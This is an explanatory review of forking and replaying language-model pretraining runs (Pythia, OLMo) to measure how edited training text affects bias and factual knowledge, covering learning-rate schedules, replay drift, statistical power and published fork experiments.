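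The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that annealing from the middle of a cosine schedule is awkward because the checkpoint has already gone through part of its decay. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a recent family of models, used a warmup–stable–decay schedule instead, in which the learning rate rises for 2,000 steps and then stays constant for most of training. When they wanted a finished model, they forked the run and annealed the branch while the main run continued at the constant rate. This schedule suits data experiments because treated and control runs can start anywhere in the constant phase with the same learning rate, and both can be annealed afterwards. *WSM* (2025), a paper on learning-rate schedules, also notes that one constant phase can support several attempts at decay, though the length and shape of each must be set in advance.

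Those settings have to match between treated and control runs. In the LLM-jp-4 tests, the length of the decay had a substantially larger effect than whether it ended at zero or at the cosine schedule's minimum. One concrete recipe comes from *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). The decay lasts about 20% as long as the constant phase, there is no new warm-up, and the batch size and other settings stay the same. With $p$ as the fraction of the decay completed, the rate is

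$$\eta = \eta_{\text{peak}}\,(1-\sqrt{p}),$$

which halves it after the first quarter and brings it to 29% at the midpoint. That study resumed each configuration from whichever checkpoint had the lowest validation loss. A fork shouldn't copy this part, because its two runs need the same branch point.

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) provides some support for skipping the annealing and trusting a comparison made at a constant learning rate. Annealing mostly preserved the ranking of models that had trained with different warm-up lengths. However, the models had only 100 million parameters, and the experiment varied the warm-up, so it is weak evidence about changes to the text.

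#### Short annealing runs for judging data

AI2 uses short annealing forks, or microanneals, to choose data for mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, describes the method for mathematical text. The team took one or a few sources, mixed in roughly the same amount of general web text, and annealed on the mixture. Nineteen of these runs used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three full mid-training runs would have used. Differences between sources showed up within 10 billion tokens.

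The model would improve during annealing even on ordinary text, so comparing it with the starting checkpoint overstates the benefit of every source. For the next generation of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), AI2 compared each microanneal with one on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It also ran full 100-billion-token anneals on candidate mixtures, because a source that helps by itself may add little alongside the others.

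*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) reports annealing runs of six lengths, from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens, each with about 10% of its examples from the domain under study. Using several lengths lets a researcher estimate how a source's value changes with scale, which a single short run can't show. Microanneals of any length show whether a source is worth including at the end of training, but they provide little evidence of how a few documents affected the original run, because they replace the whole data mixture.

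### Checks before and after training

A mistake in the data or the settings can look just like an effect of the changed text. These checks catch the most likely ones:

- Run an unchanged replay from the same branch point, on the same machines as the treated run. Banaei and colleagues relied on AI2's released run, which had used 256 processors to their 16 and some different software options. They could not rule out that this caused part of the difference on documents they had not inserted.
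- Score a control group of untargeted test items. Nadkarni and colleagues used every item outside the target set. If those scores fall as far as the target scores, the edit has probably harmed the model in general.
- Keep some test items out of the design. The OLMo 2 team looked at only 200 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while choosing its data mixture.
- Freeze the list of substitutions before training starts. It should give the position, the old tokens and the new tokens of each one, with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Banaei and colleagues checked all 24,081 substituted chunks against such a list before each of their five launches.
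- Audit the batches the run actually consumed. After training, Banaei and colleagues compared the saved data order and the surviving logs with the plan. They also confirmed that every inserted copy was in place and that 3,700 randomly drawn untouched positions matched the official text.
- Check which tokens counted towards the loss. OLMo's trainer ignores chunks in which a short sequence repeats at least 32 times in a row. This filter silently excluded 43 of the inserted chunks, and two documents received no training at all, although their text was in the right batches.
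- Compare the settings the program used with those in the configuration file. Banaei and colleagues' file set one small penalty term in the loss to $10^{-5}$, but the trainer never read that value and used its default of $10^{-4}$.

### A worked example

The following example fork, which nobody has run in this form, would test how well Pythia 1B learns invented facts from ten scattered exposures. The standard 1B model is convenient because its optimizer states are available at every checkpoint.

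The fork branches at step 80,000 and ends at step 81,000, where a released checkpoint is available to check the replay against. Each run should take roughly 35 hours on a single A100 processor, an estimate scaled down from the time reported for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The researcher writes 20 pairs of facts, such as "The river Taskel flows into Lake Orrund" and "The river Venmar flows into Lake Istrel". A coin flip decides which fact in each pair goes into the training text, and the other is held out. All the lake names have the same number of tokens and begin with different tokens. Sobotka and colleagues took this precaution with their invented words so that no answer had an advantage from its length. Each fact chosen for training appears in ten short passages with different wording, one every 100 steps.

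```
# ILLUSTRATIVE: Pythia 1B, standard Pile, steps 80,000 to 81,000

pairs = write_invented_facts(20)
inserted, held_out = flip_coin_for_each(pairs)
check_names_are_absent_from(training_data)

plan = []
for step in 80050, 80150, ..., 80950:
    for fact in inserted:
        passage = tokenize(new_wording(fact))
        old = find_unused_document(near=step, length=len(passage))
        plan.add(old.step, old.position, old.tokens, passage)
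freeze_and_hash(plan)

function train(substitutions):
    model, optimizer = load_checkpoint(80000)
    for step in 80001 to 81000:
        batch = original_batch(step - 1)     # batches count from zero
        batch = substitute(batch, step, substitutions)
        log_hash(step, batch)
        update(model, optimizer, batch, original_rate(step))
        if step is a multiple of 50: save(model)
    return model

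treated = train(plan)
control = train(nothing)                     # the unchanged replay
audit(logs, plan)

gain(fact) = score(treated, fact) - score(control, fact)
effect = mean(gain(inserted)) - mean(gain(held_out))
```

The program looks for a complete document of the right length within one sequence. If the chosen step has none, the program uses one from a nearby step and records the location of the substitution. Step 80,050 uses positions 81,970,176 to 81,971,199 in the data order, so a substitution planned for that step but found outside this range is an indexing error. The 200 passages, at about 100 tokens each, make up 0.001% of the text in the fork.

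The score is the log-probability of the correct lake after a prompt such as "The river Taskel flows into Lake". Suppose the average score for inserted facts is −9.0 in the control run and −6.1 in the treated run, a gain of 2.9 nats. Suppose the held-out facts also improve, from −9.0 to −8.7, because the model has learned that strange lake names follow this kind of sentence. Training on the facts themselves then accounts for 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6 nats, which makes the correct lake about 13 times as probable. The researcher would repeat both runs before trusting this result.

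Some of the prompts should use wording that never appeared in the inserted passages. In the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, ten of the twelve test sentences had new wording, so the models could not succeed just by completing a familiar sentence. The extra saves every 50 steps are useful because models can forget invented facts quickly. The models in those experiments lost much of what they had learned within a few hundred steps of the last insertion, so a single measurement at step 82,000 might miss an effect that was clear at 81,000.

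If the fork shows no effect, the inserted facts may have appeared too rarely in training. Sobotka and colleagues put facts into every batch for 5,000 steps because, in early trials with fewer insertions, their models failed to memorize even the facts they were trained on. The next fork could use the same branch point and replay, with 50 passages per fact instead of ten.

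## How closely does a restarted run match the original?

A replay usually ends with slightly different weights from the original run, even when the researcher has restored the data and every setting. The differences start as rounding errors and grow as training continues. For a fork, the researcher needs to know whether they also change the behaviour under study, and how large that change is compared with the effect of the edited text.

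### Why identical runs drift apart

Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so they round after almost every addition. The result can therefore depend on how the additions are grouped. For example, a 16-bit format common in training can hold only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. In that format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 2,048 + 2 is 2,050.

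A gradient is an average over a whole batch, so computing it involves a very large number of additions. EleutherAI trained Pythia 2.8B on 64 GPUs. Each GPU handled 16 of the 1,024 sequences in a batch, and the program then averaged the 64 results. A researcher with eight smaller GPUs might fit only eight sequences on each at a time. Each GPU would then have to work through 16 groups of eight and add up their gradients before the program combines the totals, a method called gradient accumulation. This groups the additions differently, so rounding makes the gradient slightly different from the original run's, although exact arithmetic would give the same one.

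The grouping can vary even on a single machine. GPUs do many additions at once, and some operations combine the results in whatever order they finish. Software can force a fixed order, which usually slows the run, but that does not help if the number of GPUs has changed.

Training amplifies these small differences because each update starts from weights that already differ, so the next gradient differs too. For example, on Adam's first step, rounding can flip the sign of a gradient very close to zero, which moves that weight a full step in the wrong direction.

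### An attempt to reproduce Pythia

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* is the most detailed public test of how closely a restarted Pythia run matches the original. The study is undated and unreviewed, and one person wrote it with help from EleutherAI staff. The author started from the published checkpoint at step 0, so the initial weights were identical, and used the software versions that EleutherAI had confirmed. None of the available machines matched the original 32 or 64 GPUs.

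The author compared each new model with the published one using two measures, both of which treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers, or vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors match in direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. The second measure is the straight-line distance between the vectors. For the 70-million-parameter model trained on the deduplicated Pile, the author ran the first 1,000 steps once on that dataset and once on the standard Pile, which was the wrong dataset for this model.

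| Step | Cosine similarity, right data | Cosine similarity, wrong data | Distance, right data | Distance, wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 0.99987 | 0.99978 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 512 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.933 | 0.922 | 113.3 | 121.7 |

From step 32 onwards, the run trained on the right dataset was slightly closer to the published weights than the run trained on the wrong one. At step 1,000, the wrong-data run was only 7% farther away. We would expect a much larger gap if rounding were the only difference between the right-data run and the original.

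The author's tests of data order make this more puzzling. At step 128, two runs on the right dataset in different orders were almost equally far from the published model, at 3.89 and 3.93. A third run shuffled the same documents by a different method and ended at 5.14, slightly farther away than the run on the wrong dataset. Perhaps drift hides the effect of order very quickly, or perhaps none of these runs used exactly the original batches. Either way, a similarity of 0.933 is not a reliable noise floor for an exact replay.

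It is also a poor guide to late forks. The test covered the start of training, when models are probably most sensitive, and did not restore a saved optimizer state, because none exists at step 0.

The author varied the hardware for the 2.8-billion-parameter model while keeping 1,024 sequences in each batch, but does not say how many training steps these figures are based on.

| GPUs | Sequences per GPU at a time | Accumulation steps | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
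|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

The author concluded that the number of accumulation steps mattered most and attributed this to rounding. This explanation came from the chatbot Claude, and the author did not test it separately. It is plausible, but the table doesn't clearly support the conclusion. On eight GPUs, reducing the accumulation steps from 16 to 8 made almost no difference, while doubling the number of GPUs brought the model noticeably closer to the original. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell which of these differences are real.

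Changing the GPU type, the software versions or the method of computing attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another) barely affected the distance between the restarted run's weights and the published weights. These changes may still matter, because two runs can be equally far from the published weights and also far from each other.

### The problem with Pythia 2.8B

The same study tested a suspicion that EleutherAI had trained pythia-2.8b-deduped on the standard Pile by mistake. The suspicion came from research on tracing where models come from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether a model's predictions carry traces of a particular training order. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least that strong if the model had no connection to that order.

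For pythia-2.8b-deduped, the p-value was 0.91 with the deduplicated order and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ with the standard one. The older version, pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0, gave the opposite result, with p-values of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ for the deduplicated order and 0.73 for the standard one. The test therefore works on a model of this size, and its result for the current model is hard to explain unless the label is wrong.

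The reproduction supports the same conclusion. In all four hardware configurations, training on the standard Pile ended closer to the published weights of the supposedly deduplicated model. The author called this convincing but not conclusive, which seems fair because the gaps are small and the 70M tests showed that the shuffling method can matter as much as the choice of dataset. The provenance test is stronger evidence. A wrong label could also explain the possible mismatch that led Lesci and colleagues to exclude the 2.8B model.

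The author also found corrupted files in several 2.8B repositories:

- In neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b and neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped, every checkpoint is a copy of the final checkpoint from the older v0 release.
- In neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1, all the checkpoints are the same, and they are almost identical to the final checkpoint of the deduplicated model.
- In pythia-2.8b, two of the file formats have that same fault. The third contains, at each step, a copy of the deduplicated model's file for that step.

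Anyone using these files to study how the standard 2.8B model developed could see no change, or could end up studying the deduplicated model instead. Comparing the standard and deduplicated versions would show almost no effect of deduplication. The copying may also explain why the provenance test gave nearly the same p-value for pythia-2.8b as for pythia-2.8b-deduped. If the two downloads held nearly the same weights, those results are not independent evidence.

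According to the author, EleutherAI had begun to fix the corrupted files. It is unclear whether the repair is complete or whether EleutherAI accepts that the deduplicated model is mislabeled. EleutherAI has corrected the similar mix-up at 14 million parameters and apologized for it on that model's download page, *Pythia-14M*.

Using another size is safer until the status of the 2.8B files is clear. A researcher who needs the 2.8B model can at least check that the files for different steps have different hashes and that the standard and deduplicated files differ. The v0 models had no noticeable faults, but they lack the dense checkpoints from the first 512 steps.

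### Similar weights and similar behaviour

Weights are an indirect measure of what a model does. If two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, the network gives the same outputs, but its weights are in a different order. A small change to a few important weights can also affect behaviour more than a large change to unimportant ones. The Pythia reproduction measured only weights, so it does not show whether the new models would answer questions differently.

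van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared behaviour across ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent from one run to the next. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

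$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On questions with four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option about 62% of the time. They can have the same overall accuracy but answer different questions correctly. Noise therefore affects an experiment that tracks a few dozen chosen facts much more than one that tracks an average over thousands of questions.

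Results on gender bias also varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspected that this was due more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias. Either way, an experimenter has to be able to distinguish the effect of edited text from that variation.

PolyPythias probably overstates how much forks differ by chance, because its runs had different initial weights and different packed sequences. But even the exact repeats by Nadkarni and colleagues did not agree completely.

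Van der Wal and colleagues compared all the other runs with seed 0. At the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M, seed 0 was the mislabelled model, so the agreement scores at those sizes partly reflect a difference in data.

### Early and late branch points

Splitting a run is a direct way to find out when its outcome becomes hard to disturb. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order. They then measured the error of networks partway between the two results. For final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and an error rate $\mathcal{E}$, the barrier between them is

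$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\mathcal{E}(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1)+\mathcal{E}(W_2)\big).$$

Suppose both copies have an error of 8%, and the worst mixture of their weights has an error of 40%. The difference, called the barrier, is 32 percentage points, which suggests that the copies reached different solutions. If the barrier is close to zero, the two solutions are linearly connected, and averaging the weights gives a network that works about as well as either copy.

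When Frankle and colleagues split the runs at the start, all but the smallest networks had large barriers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the barriers disappeared if the split came after 1.5% of training for one network or 3% for another. On the much larger ImageNet, the split had to come after 16% to 20% of training. Copies split later have less time to diverge, so Frankle and colleagues also trained some of the CIFAR-10 copies for a full-length run after the split. The result was the same, so the state of the network at the split mattered more than the time remaining.

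In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order with deterministic arithmetic, so the only difference was a small change to one copy's weights. At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the copies. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and by halfway only very large ones affected the barrier. Reordering the hidden units to line up the two networks did not reduce the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

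These results suggest that forks from the first few per cent of training will vary more by chance than later ones. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models. Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches and a slower warm-up made training more stable, while Adam made it less stable, and language models are typically trained with all three.

PolyPythias provides some evidence from language models, whose internal representations changed fastest between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then gradually settled. A Pythia fork from step 2,000 would start during that period, while the pronoun forks at 93% of training started long after it. Nadkarni and colleagues forked OLMo 2 7B at step 2,000, only 0.2% of the way through its first stage. Their forks ran for just 150 steps, so differences had little time to grow, but a longer fork from the same point could need many more repeats.

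Later checkpoints are not always more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, an older family of language models, and on two of five tasks the most heavily pretrained checkpoint was the most sensitive to disturbance. When they fine-tuned OLMo on school mathematics, it also became less stable with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning introduces a new task and new settings, so these results apply more to forks that do the same than to forks that continue on the original text and schedule.

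Kwok and colleagues note that two models may give different answers even when there is no barrier between them. A late branch point reduces one kind of variation, but finding the noise floor for a particular test requires running it on repeated forks.

### Which control is right?

The published checkpoint is a cheaper control than a fresh replay, and it is the model whose history the experiment is meant to explain. But the treated run may differ from it in more than the edited text, so the total difference has two parts:

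$$\text{treated}-\text{published}=(\text{treated}-\text{replay})+(\text{replay}-\text{published}).$$

Suppose the published model answers 62% of the target questions correctly, a replay 60%, and the treated model 57%. If we compared the treated model only with the published one, we would attribute a five-point drop in accuracy to the edit. But the replay scores two points lower without the edit, so restarting the run appears to account for two of those points and the edit for three, apart from chance variation.

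A replay on the same machines is therefore the better control for estimating the effect of an edit. However, both runs may share a mistake. If the researcher recovers the wrong data order, the treated and control runs still differ only in the edited text, so the comparison is fair, but it describes a different training run from the one EleutherAI or AI2 carried out. Comparing the replay with the published checkpoint can reveal the error.

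For Pythia, that check needs a stretch of training long enough to show a mistake. The unsigned guide to Pythia recommends replaying a single step and comparing the loss and the resulting state. The released checkpoints at steps 1 and 2 would allow a comparison of weights, but the learning rate is tiny that early. In the 70M reproduction, the distance to the published weights at step 2 was 0.00 with both the right and the wrong dataset. Replaying a later stretch twice, once in the recorded order and once in a deliberately wrong one, would be more informative. The run in the recorded order should end clearly closer to the published checkpoint.

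Replaying a run unchanged can also make the noise look too small. With fully deterministic arithmetic, every replay would be identical and the noise floor would appear to be zero. But the treated run would still diverge, partly for reasons unrelated to the content of the edit, because any change to the text disturbs the weights. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues show how far a tiny disturbance can spread.

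Placebo edits solve this problem. The researcher replaces as many passages in the control runs as in the treated runs, at the same steps, with text irrelevant to the behaviour under study, using different text for each repeat. The spread among the control runs then includes both rounding and the general disturbance from changing the data, so it is a better noise floor for the treated runs. Researchers can also include this disturbance by reordering the same text, as in AI2's OLMo 2 1B mid-training runs with seeds 42 and 42069.

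### How many runs are enough?

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a score between runs that differ only by chance, and let $n$ be the number of treated runs and also the number of control runs. The average of $n$ independent runs has a variance of $s^2/n$. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s^2}{n}}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

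As an invented example, suppose accuracy varies between control runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for the measured difference if the researcher has to estimate $s$ from the same runs.

| Runs per arm | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | ±8.6 points |
| 3 | 1.6 points | ±4.5 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | ±2.9 points |
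| 8 | 1.0 points | ±2.1 points |
| 20 | 0.6 points | ±1.3 points |

With one run per arm, the standard error would be 2.8 points and you couldn't estimate $s$ from the experiment itself, so a three-point fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret. If accuracy fell by the same average amount with five runs per arm, the confidence interval would just exclude zero.

That is not enough for planning an experiment, because the measured difference will sometimes be smaller than the true effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

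$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. With $s=2$ and $d=3$, this gives about seven, and eight is safer because a few runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. An effect of one point would need about 64 runs per arm. For the worked example on Pythia 1B, where a 1,000-step run takes roughly 35 processor hours, eight runs per arm would take about 560 hours and 64 would take about 4,500.

Reducing $s$ often takes less compute. Using more test questions averages out much of the noise from individual answers that flip by chance, and log-probabilities capture small changes that a right-or-wrong score misses. However, extra questions cannot remove a shift that affects a whole run, so testing one pair of models on 10,000 questions still leaves only one run per arm.

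The formula assumes independent runs with a similar spread in both arms, and a single failed run can make it unreliable. In PolyPythias, two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. One such run among five forks could dominate the average, so a report should give every run's score as well as the mean.

Repeated forks from one checkpoint also share everything that happened before the branch point. Twenty forks can measure an effect on that checkpoint quite precisely, but they can't show whether a model with different initial weights would respond the same way. To test that, a researcher would fork several PolyPythias seeds at the same step, with a treated and a control run for each.

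## What have forks shown about bias and factual knowledge?

Biderman and colleagues introduced this kind of fork in 2023 to study gender bias. Other researchers had reduced bias by fine-tuning models on balanced text, but little was known about how the pretraining text produced that bias. Researchers later forked AI2's models, mostly to study which documents teach a model a fact, such as that Athens is the capital of Greece, and how quickly the model forgets what it has just learned.

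### Pronouns at the end of Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens of training for four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran a longer fork over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

Two benchmarks measured bias. The first was an adapted version of WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in stereotyped occupations. The model might read about a mover who asks a librarian for directions to the books, and then choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so guessing gives about 50%. The second, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. Its score is the share of pairs where the model assigns the more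 stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

All five forks lowered the WinoBias score. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. The CrowS-Pairs score also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. The forks did about as well as the originals on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the edit had not simply damaged them.

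Biderman and colleagues do not report repeating any of these forks, or replaying the same stretch with the pronouns unchanged. Each comparison is between a single modified run and the released model, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs without the change in pronouns. This matters because the CrowS-Pairs scores were noisy over the course of training, and Biderman and colleagues left open whether the models' bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable. The agreement between model sizes is weak evidence that the drop was not due to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall together one time in 16, although the forks share a data order and so are not fully independent.

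The WinoBias scoring is a bigger problem. A model that has trained on billions of tokens with hardly any masculine pronouns may come to choose "her" everywhere. If half of the stereotyped answers are "her", a model that always chooses "her" scores 50% and looks unbiased, even if it still associates librarians with women and movers with men. A blanket preference would not push the score on a balanced test below 50%, so the result for the 6.9-billion-parameter model needs some further explanation. For the other sizes, the change in score could come from a weaker stereotype or from a general shift towards feminine pronouns.

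The edit was also general, changing pronouns throughout the text whether or not a document mentioned an occupation. It left names and nouns alone, so a sentence about a king could now refer to "her" crown. Biderman and colleagues claimed only to have isolated the effect of how often gendered terms appear, and the design is well suited to that claim. The experiment does not show that models learn stereotypes from pronouns that appear near particular occupations.

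The effect of model size also differs between the two benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues took the WinoBias results as a sign that larger models are less stereotyped, because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models started out more biased, and the researchers suggested this was because larger models learn biased patterns more strongly. Either explanation may be right, but together they could explain bias either rising or falling with size.

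The longer fork of the 1.4-billion-parameter model began when the learning rate was about a fifth of its peak, and the shorter one when it was about a ninth. The longer fork's early updates were therefore larger, so comparing the two forks does not isolate the effect of more edited text.

### Pronouns near particular professions

Nadkarni and colleagues tried a narrower edit on OLMo 2 and measured bias with a version of WinoBias that avoids the scoring problem. The model reads a sentence such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and chooses which profession the pronoun refers to. A general preference for "she" should matter much less because the pronoun is already in the sentence. The benchmark has 783 pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender. Bias is the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype minus its accuracy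 when it doesn't.

They targeted pairs that the model answered correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and incorrectly with the other, and edited only the documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs. For mostly male professions, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine, and in separate forks they did the reverse for mostly female professions. The 1B forks ran from step 5,500 to 6,000 and the 7B forks from step 2,000 to 2,150, with three runs for each condition.

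Bias fell for both model sizes and both groups of professions. The 1B model started out more biased and changed more. Because the edit worked in both directions, a general increase in feminine pronouns cannot explain the results. This experiment therefore gives better evidence than the Pythia experiment did that models learn stereotypes from the pronouns in documents about a profession.

The evidence is still not conclusive. The edit changed every pronoun of the relevant gender in a matching document, including pronouns that referred to someone else. It changed between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents, so it also altered a lot of text that had little to do with the profession. A useful control would swap the same number of pronouns in documents that don't mention the target professions. The 7B results also depend on only 29 pairs for mostly male professions and 18 for mostly female ones.

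Choosing examples in this way also fixes the accuracy gap on these pairs at 100 points in the run used for selection, so any disturbance to the model could only shrink it. An unchanged replay removes only part of this effect, so the placebo edits described earlier would help. The experiments on facts have the same problem.

### Documents that name both halves of a fact

Many studies have found that models are better at facts whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. The model may learn these facts from the documents that mention both, or facts about famous things may be easier for other reasons. Nadkarni and colleagues tested the first explanation by removing those documents. They used ParaRel, a collection of simple statements based on Wikidata, such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". They kept 12 kinds of relation, covering about 9,250 facts, and tested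 whether the model ranked the right answer above a list of others.

Each fork targeted facts that the original run had first learned at the end of the edited stretch. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that contained both names in some runs, and every document that contained either name in others. They ran each condition five times, including the unchanged replay.

| Fork | Share of training so far | Target facts | Documents replaced, both names | Documents replaced, either name |
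|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, steps 1,500–2,000 | 25% | 116–121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, steps 2,500–3,000 | 17% | 362–367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, steps 2,000–2,150 | 7% | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, steps 3,000–3,150 | 5% | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Removing the documents with both names lowered accuracy in all four forks, but accuracy stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer for each relation. Removing every document with either name suppressed learning completely in all four.

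The first result is good evidence that documents naming both halves of a fact help a model learn it. The edit was fairly small and barely changed overall word frequencies, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.003 to 0.017. Accuracy on all the other ParaRel facts hardly changed. Replacement documents about the same kind of relation had much the same effect as unrelated ones, so losing the subject area does not seem to explain the result.

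It is less clear how much of the learning these documents explain. The forks edited only the most recent 5% to 25% of training, so the model had already seen many documents with the same pairs of names. Nadkarni and colleagues list this as one possible reason for the remaining accuracy, along with chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly. Their search also matched only exact strings, so a document that used another name for Greece would have stayed in the training data. The 30.7 to 66.5 points therefore do not measure how much a model learns from other kinds of document.

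Removing every mention is much less targeted. Many ParaRel answers are countries or languages, so removing every document that contains "Canada" or "English" also removes a lot of general text. The divergence in word frequencies rose to between 0.047 and 0.096, and the answers themselves became rarer. The score ranks the candidates by their raw probability, so a model might miss a question simply because it now gives "Canada" a lower probability in general.

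The untargeted facts provide some evidence against this. Many of them have the same answers, and their average accuracy changed very little. But this average covers about 9,000 facts, including many that the model already got wrong and so could not lose. The result shows that something in the removed documents was necessary for learning the target facts in that stretch of training, but it does not show what that something was.

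Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, moving documents with both names earlier in training to promote facts. This replaced 1.3% to 9.9% of the documents in a stretch. Accuracy rose well above the majority baseline in every fork, with little change in the other facts. This is a valuable check because there are far more ways to make a model forget an answer than to make it give the right one. But no fork reached 100%, so documents with both names were not enough for every fact.

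### Documents that match exam questions

Exam questions seldom contain two names to search for. Nadkarni and colleagues took theirs from MMLU and two science question sets, OpenBookQA and SciQ. For each target question, they replaced the best BM25 or DPR matches with low-ranked documents from the next stretch of training. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

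| Model and test | Target questions | Unchanged replay | BM25 documents removed | DPR documents removed | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 160 | 89.8% (0.8) | 76.0% (0.6) | 86.0% (2.8) | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 47 | 88.7% (2.0) | 70.2% (3.0) | 78.0% (2.0) | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 424 | 89.8% (1.4) | 48.3% (2.3) | 59.4% (5.7) | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 77 | 84.8% (3.7) | 46.8% (2.1) | 57.1% (6.5) | 26.9% |
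| 7B, OpenBookQA | 50 | 78.0% (4.9) | 65.3% (4.1) | 70.0% (1.6) | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 353 | 80.6% (2.5) | 50.6% (2.4) | 55.0% (1.6) | 25.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case. The largest drop was on SciQ, where the 1B model went from 89.8% to 48.3%. Removing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference in early trials.

The unchanged replays alone had standard deviations of up to 4.9 points, so the repeats were necessary. Most of the drops are much larger than this, but two that occurred with DPR could be noise. With three runs per condition, the 1B model's 3.8-point fall on MMLU has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4.7 points, and the 7B model's 8-point fall on OpenBookQA has a margin of about 8.3.

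On every test, removing the documents that BM25 selected had a larger effect than removing those that DPR selected. GPT-5 rated BM25's matches as more relevant, which may explain the difference. BM25's documents also made up more of the text. For the 1B model on SciQ, removing them replaced 18.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.3% for DPR, so some of the difference may come from the amount of text replaced.

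The loss of particular answers is also hard to separate from the loss of science in general. Both search methods find documents on the same subject as the question, and the replacements were among the documents least similar to the questions. In the 7B fork for SciQ, BM25 removal replaced 26% of all tokens. A model that trains on much less science will probably do worse on science questions even if none of the missing documents contained an answer. Scores for untargeted questions would have helped to show how general the damage was, but Nadkarni and colleagues do not report them alongside these results.

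DPR removal for the 1B model on MMLU replaced 11% of the documents and lowered the score by only 3.8 points. In that fork, changing that much text did not by itself cause a large drop. The 13.8-point drop with BM25, from the same branch point and on the same questions, therefore probably reflects what the removed documents contained.

The promotion experiments on these exams had mixed results. With documents chosen by BM25, accuracy on SciQ rose from 20.4% to 47.1% for the 1B model and from 11.9% to 59.4% for the 7B model, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 13.6% to 53.7% for the 7B model. But the 1B model's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose only from 15.2% to 22.7%, and with DPR documents it fell to 13.6%.

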